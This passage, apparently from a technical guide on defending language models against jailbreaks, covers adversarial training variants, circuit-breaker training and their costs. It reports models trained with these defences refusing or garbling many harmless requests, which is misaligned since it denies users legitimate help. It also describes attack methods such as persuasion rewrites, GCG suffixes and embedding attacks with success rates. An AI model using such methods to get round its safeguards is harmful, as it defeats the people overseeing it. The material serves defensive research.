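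### Starting from rewritten prompts

An attack that rephrases a request moves it a long way in embedding space, much further than a ball of radius 0.05 or 0.075 around the original tokens. The method that *MIXAT* proposes, MixAT, deals with this by moving the centre of the ball. It first replaces the request with a rewritten version and then runs the embedding attack on the rewritten one:

$$\mathcal N(x)=\{x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

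$\mathcal R(x)$ is a set of rewritten prompts from PAP, an attack in which a language model rephrases the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The strategies are sampled at random during training. The prompts take little compute to generate because they don't have to be optimised against the model being trained.

Each batch uses rewritten prompts with probability $\alpha$, a mixing parameter unrelated to the step size above, and the plain requests otherwise. The embedding attack applies in both cases. In DualAT, a simpler variant, each batch has either rewritten prompts without perturbation or plain requests with it. At $\alpha=0$, both variants amount to CAT on a shorter schedule. At $\alpha=1$, DualAT trains only on unperturbed rewritten prompts.

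The sweep below used Zephyr 7B, 40 HarmBench requests and one training run per setting. The figures are success rates in percent.

| $\alpha$ | MixAT, plain requests | MixAT, at least one attack | DualAT, plain requests | DualAT, at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 5 | 47.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 20 | 2.5 | 15 |
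| 0.9 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 77.5 |

The ends of the sweep give the clearest evidence for combining the two attacks. Training on perturbations alone left an at-least-one ASR of 75% and training on rewritten prompts alone left 77.5%, while training on perturbed rewritten prompts left 12.5%. Using rewritten prompts in only a tenth of the batches gave most of the gain, cutting MixAT's rate from 75% to 22.5%, and the rate showed no trend above a share of 0.3. The default share of 0.5 is a reasonable middle value, because a model that never sees plain harmful requests in training starts to answer some of them.

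Small differences in this table are unreliable, especially for moderately robust models, because results vary between runs. The MixAT paper reports three runs of the attacks against the same CAT model, in which the at-least-one ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%, and the ASR for PAIR was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. Three runs against a MixAT model gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. The gaps between MixAT and CAT are larger than this variation, but the differences between neighbouring values of $\alpha$ are too small to rank them reliably.

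Suffix attacks are the main remaining weakness. A variant of MixAT adds GCG suffixes, each found with 100 search steps, to a tenth of the training mix and also perturbs the embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced GCG success from 22.5% to 2.5% and the at-least-one attack success rate from 25% to 15%, but a run takes about eight times as long as ordinary MixAT. A developer with a small budget is probably better off spending the money on testing.

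The static version of MixAT computed every attack once, on the original model, before training started. Its at-least-one ASR was 25% on Zephyr and 55% on Llama 3, compared with 15% and 25% when attacks were computed against the current weights during training. The static models were slightly more useful, which fits with weaker training. Computing attacks in advance probably makes them less effective for the same reason it weakens GCG suffixes.

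### Refinements from 2026

Three papers from 2026 keep the embedding or hidden-state attack and change something around it.

Zhang and colleagues changed how the losses in a batch add up. CAT and CAPO average them, so a few prompts on which the attack still works can disappear among many on which it fails. WARDEN, their method, minimises the worst average over all reweightings of the batch that stay within a distance $r$ of equal weights, measured by KL divergence. This is equivalent to minimising

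$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\!\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $\kappa$ is a small constant for stability, and $\lambda\ge0$ controls how sharp the reweighting is. Each example gets a weight proportional to $\exp(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa))$. For a batch with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, equal weights would give the hard example 25% of the total. With $\lambda+\kappa=5$ it gets 43%, and with $\lambda+\kappa=1$ it gets 95%.

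WARDEN's results depended heavily on how it set $\lambda$. On Mistral 7B with CAPO, the average success rate over four attacks was 44.1% without reweighting. It fell to 20.6% when WARDEN recomputed the best $\lambda$ at each step and to 36.9% when it learned $\lambda$ slowly from a starting value of 5, but rose to 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5. A radius $r$ of about 0.1 worked best, and larger values put too much weight on a few examples.

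Reweighting can also make a model refuse too many harmless commands. With CAPO on Zephyr, it lowered the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless commands answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. CAT on Llama 3 with a learned $\lambda$ reached 0% attack success but answered only 65% of harmless commands, down from 100%. On the same two models, reweighting MixAT lowered attack success, and the reweighted models answered every harmless command. CAPO's answer rate may have fallen most because its loss includes no ordinary conversations to counteract the refusals.

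The second refinement acts on the embedding matrix. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, derive an error bound for a simplified linear transformer under attack. The bound is smaller when the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, are neither very large nor very small. Their method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on the spread of these values to the CAT loss:

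$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, $\bar\sigma$ is their mean, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, not CAPO's $\beta$. ER-CAT had mixed results across six models. Usefulness is measured as a win rate against an older reference model's answers in open conversation. On Vicuna 7B, the win rate rose from 36.7% under CAT to 65.1% under ER-CAT, compared with 76.9% for the original model. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, and ER-CAT was less useful than CAT on four of the six models. Attack success fell on some models, such as from 23.6% to 15.6% for GCG on Llama 2, and rose on others, such as from 7.8% to 16% for PAIR on Vicuna.

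The comparison also changes two things at once, because ER-CAT adds a penalty and Fu and Wang lowered the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight on its own should make a model more useful and less robust, and ER-CAT shows this pattern on Vicuna and, more mildly, on Mistral. Varying the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 showed no clear trend, which they attribute to the optimiser rescaling the gradients. A run with an adversarial weight of 0.1 and no penalty would show how much the penalty contributes. Until someone reports such a run, ER-CAT is worth trying only after ordinary CAT is working, and a developer can get part of its effect by lowering the adversarial weight.

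He and colleagues cut the computation per LAT training step by about 20%, working with classifiers built on language models rather than chat models. In their setup, the inner loop that finds the perturbation takes eight gradient steps and uses about two-thirds of the computation, so they run it on a smaller copy of the model. To make the copy, they rank the neurons in the feed-forward blocks by the size of their activation times the gradient of the loss and remove the lowest-ranking 25%. They then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model.

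They also replaced the weight updates with ReFT, a method that freezes the model and learns a small correction to its hidden states at one layer:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

$R$ picks out a few directions in the hidden state, and the learned $W$ and $b$ set new values along them. Correcting only the last token did not protect the classifier, because attention carries the perturbation over from earlier tokens, so the correction has to cover every token under attack. Together, the two changes reduce computation per step by 29.6% on average and train only 0.0118% of the parameters, with a loss of robustness that He and colleagues call moderate. These tests used a classifier, which outputs only a label, so they don't show whether a chat model would keep its conversational quality. The pruned copy looks easier to apply to chat models than the ReFT correction, which would have to stop a harmful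 answer over hundreds of generated tokens.

### Choosing the layer, radius, steps and prompts

A developer should choose the layer before the radius, because the same radius can give attacks of different strength at different layers. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so a radius that makes a strong attack at layer 4 may make a weak one at layer 28. The embeddings are the simplest starting point, since their average length is a natural unit for the radius and several settings have been published. For hidden layers, He and colleagues found that corrections in early or middle layers worked and corrections near the end generally did not. They studied where to place a defence in classifiers, so their result is only a hint about where to perturb a chat model.

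Published perturbation radii for 7B and 8B models cluster between 0.05 and 0.075. Xhonneux and colleagues used 0.05 for Llama 2 and Mistral and 0.075 for Zephyr, *MIXAT* uses 0.075, and Fu and Wang used 0.05 for all six of their models. Smaller models seem to need a larger radius, but the evidence is unclear. For Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, the CAT paper gives 0.1 in its text and 0.3 in its table of settings, a difference large enough to produce quite different models. A sensible procedure is to start at 0.05 and raise the radius until the usefulness checks begin to fail.

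The number of steps and the step size together limit how large the perturbation can get. For the 7B models, CAT used ten steps of size 0.0001. Each step changes all 4,096 numbers of an embedding by that amount, which is a distance of 0.0001 × √4096 = 0.0064, so ten steps cover at most 0.064. With Zephyr's radius setting of 0.075, the perturbation could never reach the edge of the ball if the average embedding were longer than about 0.85, and increasing the radius would have no effect. This calculation assumes that the code applies the step size as the paper states it. Developers can check any implementation by logging the average length of $\delta$ at the end of the inner loop. One-step attacks are useful for trying many settings quickly before a final run with ten steps.

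Starting prompts come last because they can be added to a working CAT run. Half rewritten and half plain requests is a reasonable default, and the embedding attack should run on both. The schedule can also be shorter, since MixAT trains for two epochs and CAT for five. On Zephyr, CAT with the short schedule reached an at-least-one ASR of 75%, against 67.5% for a full-length run, and the short run had slightly better exam scores. CAT's results vary so much between repeated attacks that this gap in ASR is no real difference in robustness.

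### Signs of a failed run

A model can still score well on exams after becoming much less useful in conversation. In Fu and Wang's tests, CAT reduced Mistral's win rate in open conversation from 91% to 15.8%. When Zhang and colleagues trained a slightly different version of Mistral with CAT, its MMLU score fell by less than one point. A developer who tracks only multiple-choice scores would miss a loss of this size, so every checkpoint evaluation should include a few dozen graded conversations.

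Measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests also takes more than one test. The retrained CAT model in *MIXAT* answered 95% of the 40 harmless commands that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote, but only 50% of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The undefended Zephyr answered 98.8% of XSTest. The original CAT version of Zephyr answered nearly all of the harmless commands, but refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions when the chat template was used. Three MixAT runs that differed only in their random seed scored 88.4%, 74% and 62.8% on XSTest, so a single run can't show whether a good score comes from the setting or the seed.

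As with R2D2, a low training loss may only mean that the training attacks were weak. One check is to attack the embeddings with no limit on the size of the perturbation. This attack should always succeed, and it did on every model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. If it fails, the gradients are no longer informative, and the apparent robustness within the training radius should not be trusted. Another check is to repeat the bounded attack with many more steps than training used. If the harmful answer becomes much more likely, the model has learned to resist only short attacks.

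Weight precision can also change the result. *MIXAT* trained and tested Zephyr with and without 4-bit rounding of the weights. CAT's at-least-one ASR was 67.5% with rounding in both training and testing and 90% with no rounding. MixAT's was 15% with rounding and 22.5% without. Part of the gap for CAT could be noise, but ASR was higher without rounding for both methods. Developers who train in 4-bit precision and then publish the full-precision weights should test the files they publish.

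## Running circuit-breaker training on hidden states

Representation Rerouting (RR) replaces the inner loop of adversarial training with a loss on the model's hidden states for harmful text. Zou and colleagues observe that an attacker has to steer the model through a whole answer, token by token, so the defender can interfere at every token. They argue that the defender then needs examples of harmful answers, which are easier to cover than all the inputs that might produce them.

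### Two copies of the model and two sets of text

RR compares a chat model with the same model plus LoRA adapters. Training changes only the adapters, so switching them off gives back the original model, and one set of the original weights in memory is enough.

The harmful set, which Zou and colleagues call the Circuit Breaker Set, holds text that should trigger the breaker, such as a full answer to a request for malware. The retain set holds text on which nothing should change, mostly ordinary conversations. One update has five steps:

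1. Draw a batch from each set.
2. Run both batches through both versions of the model and record the hidden states at a few chosen layers.
3. On the harmful batch, compute the rerouting loss, which is high while the two versions' states point the same way.
4. On the retain batch, compute the retain loss, which is the distance between the two versions' states.
5. Add the losses, with weights that shift over the run, and update the adapters.

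Neither loss looks at the model's output, so RR needs no refusal sentence and no target answer.

### The two losses on small vectors

Let $h$ be the original model's hidden state for a token of harmful text and $h'$ the adapted model's state for the same token. The rerouting loss is their cosine similarity, cut off at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\left(0,\;\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)$$

The retain loss, on a token of harmless text, is the ordinary distance:

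$$\mathcal{L}_r=\|h-h'\|_2$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the original state was $h=(3,4)$, which has length 5. The table gives each loss for several new states.

| New state $h'$ | Cosine similarity | Loss if the text is harmful | Loss if the text is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 5) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.16 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
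| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The rerouting loss depends only on a harmful state's direction, so doubling the state's length doesn't change the loss. A quarter turn, to (−4, 3), brings the loss to zero. The cut-off keeps it at zero if the state turns further, so training doesn't keep pushing harmful states away, much as CAT's cut-offs limit its away term. Harmless states have to keep both their direction and their length.

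In a model with 4,096 numbers per state, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to $h$, and the loss is the same for all of them. RR therefore pushes harmful states away from their original direction without specifying a new one. The later layers then receive states unlike any they received in training, which is probably why the output turns into nonsense. Zou and colleagues mention two more meaningful destinations, a refusal direction and the embedding of the token that ends a text, but leave both for later work.

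LoRA corrections are normally initialised to zero, so at the start of a run the trained model's hidden states exactly match the original model's. Their cosine similarity is then at its maximum, where its gradient is zero. Rounding errors, which an optimiser such as Adam magnifies, are probably enough to get the states moving, so a rerouting loss that stays near 1 for the first few updates is not necessarily a bug.

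Anyone who reimplements RR also has to decide whether to square the retain loss. The published algorithm uses the plain distance, while Simko and colleagues square it. The gradient of the plain distance is the same size for small and large drift, but squaring makes the gradient very small when drift is small.

### The coefficient schedule

The two losses enter the total with weights that depend on the step $t$ out of $T$:

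$$c_s=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

With $\alpha=5$ and $T=150$, the weights are:

| Step | Rerouting weight $c_s$ | Retain weight $c_r$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.98 | 0.02 | 299 to 1 |
| 75 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 3 to 1 |
| 150 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1 to 1 |

At the start of training, nearly all the weight is on the rerouting loss, which pushes harmful states away. By the end, the rerouting and retain losses have equal weights. The retain loss can start with little weight because it is zero at first, and harmless states drift only once the rerouting loss has moved the adapters. Equal weights don't give the losses equal influence, because the rerouting loss can't exceed 1, while the retain loss is measured in units of hidden-state length and has no upper limit.

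Zou and colleagues used $\alpha=5$ for Mistral 7B and $\alpha=10$ for Llama 3 8B. In the formula as printed, $\alpha$ multiplies the whole loss, so it doesn't change the balance between the two terms. A larger $\alpha$ should also make little difference with Adam, which rescales gradients. A developer who wants a more protective or a more useful model would do better to change the shape of the schedule, for example by letting $c_r$ rise faster or by ending the run at a ratio other than 1 to 1.

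### Layers, adapters and tokens

The remaining settings are the same for both models. Training runs for 150 steps with a batch size of 16, applies the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and puts adapters in every linear module in layers 0 to 20. If each batch takes 16 examples from each set, the run uses 2,400 harmful examples. Training takes about 20 minutes on one A100.

The adapters stop at layer 20 because a loss on the hidden states there doesn't depend on later layers, so adapters in those layers would receive no gradient from it. Both models have 32 layers, and the last 11 stay unchanged.

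Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to both the user's and the assistant's text in the harmful set to improve robustness. The circuit breaker can therefore trigger while the model is still reading the request, but a harmless question with the same vocabulary can probably trigger it too. They trained adapters instead of the full weights because this was more stable and preserved harmless behaviour better.

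The method can be adapted to other kinds of model mainly by changing the training data. For a model built on Mistral 7B that takes images as well as text, Zou and colleagues froze the image encoder, targeted only layer 16, put adapters in layers 14 to 16 and alternated between text and image examples. The loss covered all tokens after the image. Images optimised to extract harmful answers succeeded on 14.3% of 133 requests, down from 91%. For an agent that calls software functions, they added harmful and harmless function calls to the two training sets. When forced to begin its answer with the function's name, Llama 3 made 82% of the harmful calls before this training and 14% after. The test had only 100 requests and used a language model as judge, but the drop is far too large for either to explain.

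### Building the sets for a model that already refuses

Zou and colleagues used an uncensored language model to generate the harmful set, which consists of short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They then dropped every sample with a BLEU score above 0.3 against any HarmBench request. BLEU measures shared word sequences, so this filter removes near copies but could miss a paraphrased HarmBench request. The choice of training categories also matters, because protection transfers only partly from one kind of harm to another.

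Models such as Llama 3 already refuse most plain harmful requests, so the hidden states such a request produces are largely those that lead to a refusal. Rerouting these states would damage a working refusal mechanism and do little to change the states that produce harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the harmful requests from the training set and kept the answers. The model then processes harmful text with no request before it to refuse, which is closer to its situation after a successful jailbreak.

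This change lowered the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 5.8% to 2.5% across six attacks, and the model's MT-Bench conversation score stayed at about 8 out of 10.

The retain set for both models contains UltraChat, a set of general conversations that R2D2 also uses, and XSTest, a set of requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3 it also includes refusals of harmful requests. Without these refusals, the average ASR was lower, at 0.6%, but the model became less useful. Refusals and harmful answers deal with the same subjects, so a loss that changes the model's representations of harmful answers tends to disturb its representations of refusals unless the retain set preserves them. The lower ASR without refusals probably comes from the circuit breaker responding to the subject itself. Zou and colleagues did not add refusals for Mistral 7B, which they describe as having no refusal training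 to protect.

### Random targets and RMU, the forerunner

RR developed from RMU, the unlearning method that Sheshadri and colleagues later combined with latent adversarial training. RMU also moves hidden states on dangerous text, but gives them a destination. Its loss is

$$\|h'-c\,r\|_2$$

where $r$ is a random direction that stays fixed through training and $c$ is a large constant. Zou and colleagues found that $c$ needed extensive tuning, so they also tried versions that compare only directions and draw a new random vector at each step. One version used vectors with only positive entries (RandP) and another used vectors centred on zero (RandC). The table shows the average ASR in percent over six attacks.

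| Target for harmful states | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles to the original (RR) | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Fixed random vector (RMU) | did not converge | 2.8 |
| New positive random vector each step (RandP) | 9.7 | 6.1 |

RandC also failed to converge on Llama 3, probably because its targets cancel out. Random vectors centred on zero are almost at right angles to each other in a high-dimensional space, so each step pulls in a new direction and the pulls average out to almost zero. RandP's targets have only positive entries. If these are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, two targets have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. RandP therefore pulls in roughly the same direction throughout training, even though its targets are nominally random.

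In the Mistral column, both random-target losses gave a lower ASR than RR, but they also made the model less useful, with RMU scoring 7.1 on MT-Bench against 7.5 for RR. The ablations support the cosine loss as more stable and better at preserving usefulness, but they don't show that it always protects best.

### What a broken generation looks like

When the circuit breaker activates after the answer has begun, the model typically writes a few plausible words and then becomes incoherent. In one published example, a Llama 3 model trained with RR was asked about making a poison gas at home, and its answer began "1. It's crucial. In. For." Other answers repeat a word or part of a word until they reach the length limit.

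To examine the hidden states behind this behaviour, Zou and colleagues prefilled the opening of a harmful answer and compared the states of the original Llama 3 and the RR version token by token. At layer 5 the states stayed close, as expected, since the loss first applies at layer 10. From layer 10 onwards their cosine similarity dropped sharply during the prefilled words, before the model had generated anything. In many cases the norms of the states also grew much larger, though no term in the loss encourages this.

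When the circuit breaker trips depends on the wording. After the researchers hyphenated a key word in the prefilled text, the breaker in Mistral 7B tripped only once generation had started. The cosine similarity fell only slightly, while the hidden-state lengths at later layers rose steeply. With another prompt, the lengths clearly changed at layer 20 but barely changed at layer 10.

These observations suggest three ways to detect a tripped breaker:

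- **Direction.** Run the original model alongside and watch the cosine between the two at layer 20. This needs a second pass through the lower layers for every token.
- **Length.** Watch the length of the hidden states at layer 20 and set a threshold from ordinary conversations. This needs only one model, and it would have caught the hyphenated case more clearly.
- **Output text.** Measure how improbable the generated text is, usually as perplexity. Nonsense scores high, but only after the model has written some of it.

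Zou and colleagues propose a small classifier on the hidden states that stops generation and shows the user a message. They also trained such classifiers as a defence without RR. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the classifier out, so it does little against attackers. It is still worth shipping because ordinary users would otherwise get gibberish when the breaker trips by mistake.

Researchers usually count unnecessary refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This search misses broken answers, so it would have understated RR's refusal rate. Zou and colleagues therefore also counted improbable text as refusal when they tested 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. RR raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3, while R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests.

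### Cygnet

Zou and colleagues also report on Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling hidden states. It scored higher than the original model on MT-Bench (8.21 against 8.05) and on a set of six knowledge and reasoning tests (71.9 against 68.8). Its average ASR was 0.8%, compared with 3.8% for RR alone, and only the attack on input embeddings succeeded.

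These are the best figures in the paper, but they are weak evidence about RR. Zou and colleagues describe Cygnet's added ingredients only in general terms, so a developer can't rebuild the model or tell which part raised its scores. RR alone left usefulness almost unchanged on the same tests, so the gains must come from the other ingredients.

### RepBend: measuring distance instead of direction

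The most direct successor is RepBend, which Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, built from activation steering. Steering changes a model's behaviour at run time by adding the difference between two sets of hidden states, and RepBend turns such differences into a training loss. Let $v_s$ be the change in hidden states on safe text between the original and the adapted model, and $v_u$ the change on harmful text. The loss is

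$$\tfrac12\|v_s\|_2-\alpha\|v_u\|_2-\beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term keeps safe states in place, like the retain loss in RR. The second pushes harmful states away from their original positions. The third rewards similarity among the states in $A_u$, which come from harmful requests followed by either harmful answers or refusals. The fourth, a KL term, penalises differences between the adapted and original models' next-token predictions on harmless text.

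The third term, a similarity term, gives RepBend a target for the hidden states on harmful answers, which RR lacks. The first term holds the states on safe text in place, including those on refusals of harmful requests. The states on harmful answers are free to move, and the similarity term pulls them towards the refusals. In the ablations, protection became much worse without the similarity term ($\beta=0$) and hardly changed across a range of non-zero values of $\beta$. Yousefpour and colleagues found garbled answers to only 3 of 320 HarmBench requests on Llama 3. Mistral produced more of them, which they attribute to its weaker original safety training, since a less safe model needs heavier bending.

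Without the cosine, the loss can keep falling as the hidden state grows. Suppose the harmful state from before, $h=(3,4)$, has moved to (−4, 3). RR's rerouting loss is zero there and stays zero if the state moves further to (−40, 30). RepBend's push term, with $\alpha=0.5$, falls from −3.5 to −25.1 over the same move. Simko and colleagues point out that such terms can decrease towards minus infinity, so the method has to specify when training stops.

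Yousefpour and colleagues stopped after 300 steps on Mistral 7B and 450 on Llama 3 8B, with a batch size of 16, LoRA rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The loss weights were $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.3$. They applied the push from layer 20 to the last layer and held the safe states at every layer. They acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to these settings, especially the loss weights. The values they list for their search give 4,500 combinations, not counting the choice of layers, and the search took 60 hours on sixteen L40S GPUs. For Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 14B, they retuned only the learning rate and the number of steps. The settings transferred unevenly. Qwen's compliance with plain HarmBench requests fell from 17.2% to 7.5%, and it still answered nearly all harmless requests phrased as jailbreaks. Gemma's compliance fell from 11.6% to 6.6%, but its answer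 rate on those harmless requests dropped from 98.8% to 82.8%.

### RR and RepBend on the same data

Yousefpour and colleagues compared RepBend with RR models that they trained on their own data and with the RR models that Zou and colleagues released. The average ASR covers eight attack benchmarks, and the last two columns give the share of harmless requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

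| Model | Training | Average ASR | XSTest answered | Harmless jailbreak-style requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | RR, released | 11.7 | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| Mistral 7B | RR, retrained | 19.2 | 86.9 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B | RepBend | 3.2 | 84.9 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | RR, released | 8.0 | 85.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | RR, retrained | 8.6 | 84.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | RepBend | 3.1 | 84.1 | 89.2 |

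RepBend has the lowest ASR on both models. Its lead over RR may partly reflect tuning, since its developers searched many settings for RepBend but list a single configuration for RR ($\alpha=15$, 200 steps and a learning rate of 0.0001).

The two RR rows for Llama 3 are more useful for planning a run. The two models have almost the same ASR, but the released model refuses or gives garbled answers to nearly half of the harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, while the retrained model does so for only about a tenth. The most likely explanation is that the retrained model's data included harmless prompts from two collections of jailbreak attempts, while the released model's retain set had only ordinary conversations, XSTest and refusals, although the step count and learning rate also differ. Adding harmless jailbreak-style requests to the retain set takes almost no extra compute.

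The released models were trained on XSTest, so their scores on it would not have revealed the problem. A developer who puts XSTest in the retain set needs another test for unnecessary refusals.

Measurements of how well RepBend preserves a model's usefulness conflict. Yousefpour and colleagues measured 73% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the Llama 3 version, against 74.5% before training. Simko and colleagues tested the public RepBend model and got 49%, against 75.4% for the original. On the version of TruthfulQA that asks for written answers, they found that the score fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. The same model lost only 3.5 points on MMLU, so multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage, as they did with CAT. The prompt format or the checkpoint could explain why the two groups' results differ.

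### Setting relative distances with a triplet loss

Simko and colleagues treat RR and RepBend as forms of contrastive learning, an older family of methods that train a model to put similar items close together and different items far apart. A contrastive loss from 2006 becomes exactly the rerouting loss when the distance is one minus the cosine similarity and the margin is 1. By that standard, RR lacks a way to gather the harmful states in one place and a way to separate them from the harmless ones. RepBend gathers the harmful states but has no term for the separation.

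Their replacement is a triplet loss. For a harmful state it is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(h',p)-d(h',h)+m\big)$$

where $h$ is the old state, $p$ is the average of the new harmful states in the batch and $m$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 5 and a state is 6 away from the average and 4 away from its old position. The loss is 6 − 4 + 5 = 7. If the state moves to within 2 of the average and 8 away from its old position, the loss is zero and the push stops. Because only the difference between the distances counts, the loss can't run off to minus infinity as RepBend's can. A matching loss keeps harmless states close to their old positions and away from the harmful average, and a KL term plays the same part as in RepBend.

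The triplet method performed about as well as RR in an ablation without the gathering and separation terms, even though it had different training data. This suggests that the full method's improvement over RR comes from those terms and not from better examples. On Llama 3, a GCG variant that optimises for the judged harmfulness of the answer succeeded on 13.8% of 80 requests against the released RR model and on none against the triplet model. The improvement was smaller on Mistral, which remained easier to attack.

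### Adding an adversary to RR

On its own, RR learns only from the harmful states that the training text produces. If a jailbreak puts the model into a different state, the circuit breaker may not trip. An adversary that changes the hidden states during training can supply harder examples, but this brings back the inner loop of adversarial training.

Simko and colleagues added their trained attack module to the triplet method, retraining the module periodically as the defended model changed. The strongest test attacked the embeddings under six settings and counted the worst result for each of 41 requests. Judged by StrongREJECT, a classifier that grades how useful a harmful answer is, the attack succeeded on 12 requests against released RR, 5 against the triplet method and 2 with the module added. The HarmBench judge, which often counts broken answers as harmful, gave 37, 27 and 31. On the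 GCG variant, adding the module raised the success rate from 0% to 3.8%, which is three requests. So most of the measured gain over RR came from the triplet loss, and the module's share is within the noise of a test this small.

RR combined with LAT is closer to the original methods because it keeps the rerouting loss. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Ignorance* as a baseline for a different defence, which removes texts about dangerous biology from the pretraining data. They applied RR to their own 6.9-billion-parameter models at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, whereas Zou and colleagues used only two layers. In the combined version, LAT perturbs the hidden states at the same six layers, with four optimisation steps per update. This inner loop is lighter than CAT's, which takes ten steps, but it still requires several times the computation of a plain RR update.

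O'Brien and colleagues found RR with and without LAT comparable overall, though adding LAT made models somewhat more resistant to some attacks through the prompt. They measured accuracy on questions about biology that could help a weapons effort. The models had no chat training and no refusals to bypass, so this is weak evidence about jailbreaks. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, models trained on filtered data could use it to answer correctly, while models with RR, with or without LAT, mostly could not. Rerouting seems to interfere with the model's handling of a subject, including material the user supplies, which helps against misuse but also hinders people with a legitimate reason to ask.

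## Counting what one robust model costs

Papers on jailbreak defences usually report the processor time of one successful training run. A developer pays for more than that, because some runs fail and telling the good ones from the bad takes compute too. A better unit is the compute for one finished model that meets two bars set in advance, a maximum attack success rate and a minimum level of usefulness. In A100-hours, that is

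$$C = C_{\text{data}} + k\,(C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{check}}) + C_{\text{test}}$$

$C_{\text{data}}$ is the compute for generating the training text, $C_{\text{train}}$ for one training run, $C_{\text{check}}$ for the quick tests on each trained model, and $C_{\text{test}}$ for the full test of the model chosen for release. $k$ is the number of runs needed to get a model over both bars. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ averages $1/p$. When no setting of a method clears both bars, no amount of compute is enough, however short each run is.

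Data is a small part of the cost for all the methods here. *MIXAT* reports a cost of less than a dollar per run for the rewritten prompts, and R2D2 and CAT use public datasets. RR needs a few thousand short harmful answers from an uncensored model. Zou and colleagues don't report the generation time, but it should be less than an A100-hour, and the same set can be reused for every later run.

### The published training times

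The first four rows come from the papers that introduced each method. The last three come from *MIXAT*, which trained CAT, LAT and MixAT on Zephyr 7B.

| Method | Reported time | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 16 hours on eight A100s | 128 |
| CAT | 780 updates at 3.2 seconds | 0.69 |
| CAPO | 360 updates at 3.2 seconds | 0.32 |
| RR | 20 minutes on one A100 | 0.33 |
| CAT, retrained | 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s | 13.3 |
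| MixAT | 4 hours on two A100s | 8.0 |
| LAT, retrained | 1 hour 40 minutes on one H200 | about 6.4 |

The LAT figure is a conversion based on MixAT, which took 8 A100-hours or 2.1 H200-hours on the same model. One hour on the H200, a newer and faster Nvidia processor, was therefore equivalent to about 3.8 A100-hours.

Based on the original papers' figures, RR and CAPO each take about 20 minutes, CAT takes twice as long, and R2D2 takes 384 to 400 times as long. The CAT and CAPO figures are less reliable because they are calculated by multiplying the time for one update by the number of updates, whereas Zou and colleagues report the length of a training run.

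The retrained CAT model suggests that this multiplication gives too low a number. *MIXAT* retrained CAT with 760 updates, almost as many as the original run, but each took about 32 seconds on two processors instead of 3.2 seconds on one. Total processor time was 19 times as high, which reduces R2D2's processor time from 185 times CAT's to about 10 times.

Part of the gap probably comes from memory. CAT needed 47 GB on Zephyr, more than the 40 GB on each of these A100s. If the software split the model's layers between two cards, each card would have been idle much of the time. Counting only one of the two cards still gives 6.7 A100-hours, so the split can't explain the whole gap. The 3.2 seconds may leave out overheads such as loading data and saving checkpoints.

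A developer should budget with the measured 13.3 A100-hours and treat 0.69 as a best case. If CAPO's updates are slower by the same factor, a CAPO run takes about 6 A100-hours, and RR clearly needs the least compute to train. There is also less evidence for CAPO at this size. Xhonneux and colleagues timed it on Mistral 7B but list its full settings only for models of 2 and 3.8 billion parameters. Their results include a Zephyr 7B model labelled CAPO, but this looks like a mistake, because the main text reports the same model's results as CAT's.

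### Where the figure of 299 comes from

Xhonneux and colleagues claim that their training needs at least 299 times less compute than R2D2. They count passes, where a forward pass runs one text through the model and a backward pass computes the gradients. The 299 is the ratio of R2D2's total to CAPO's:

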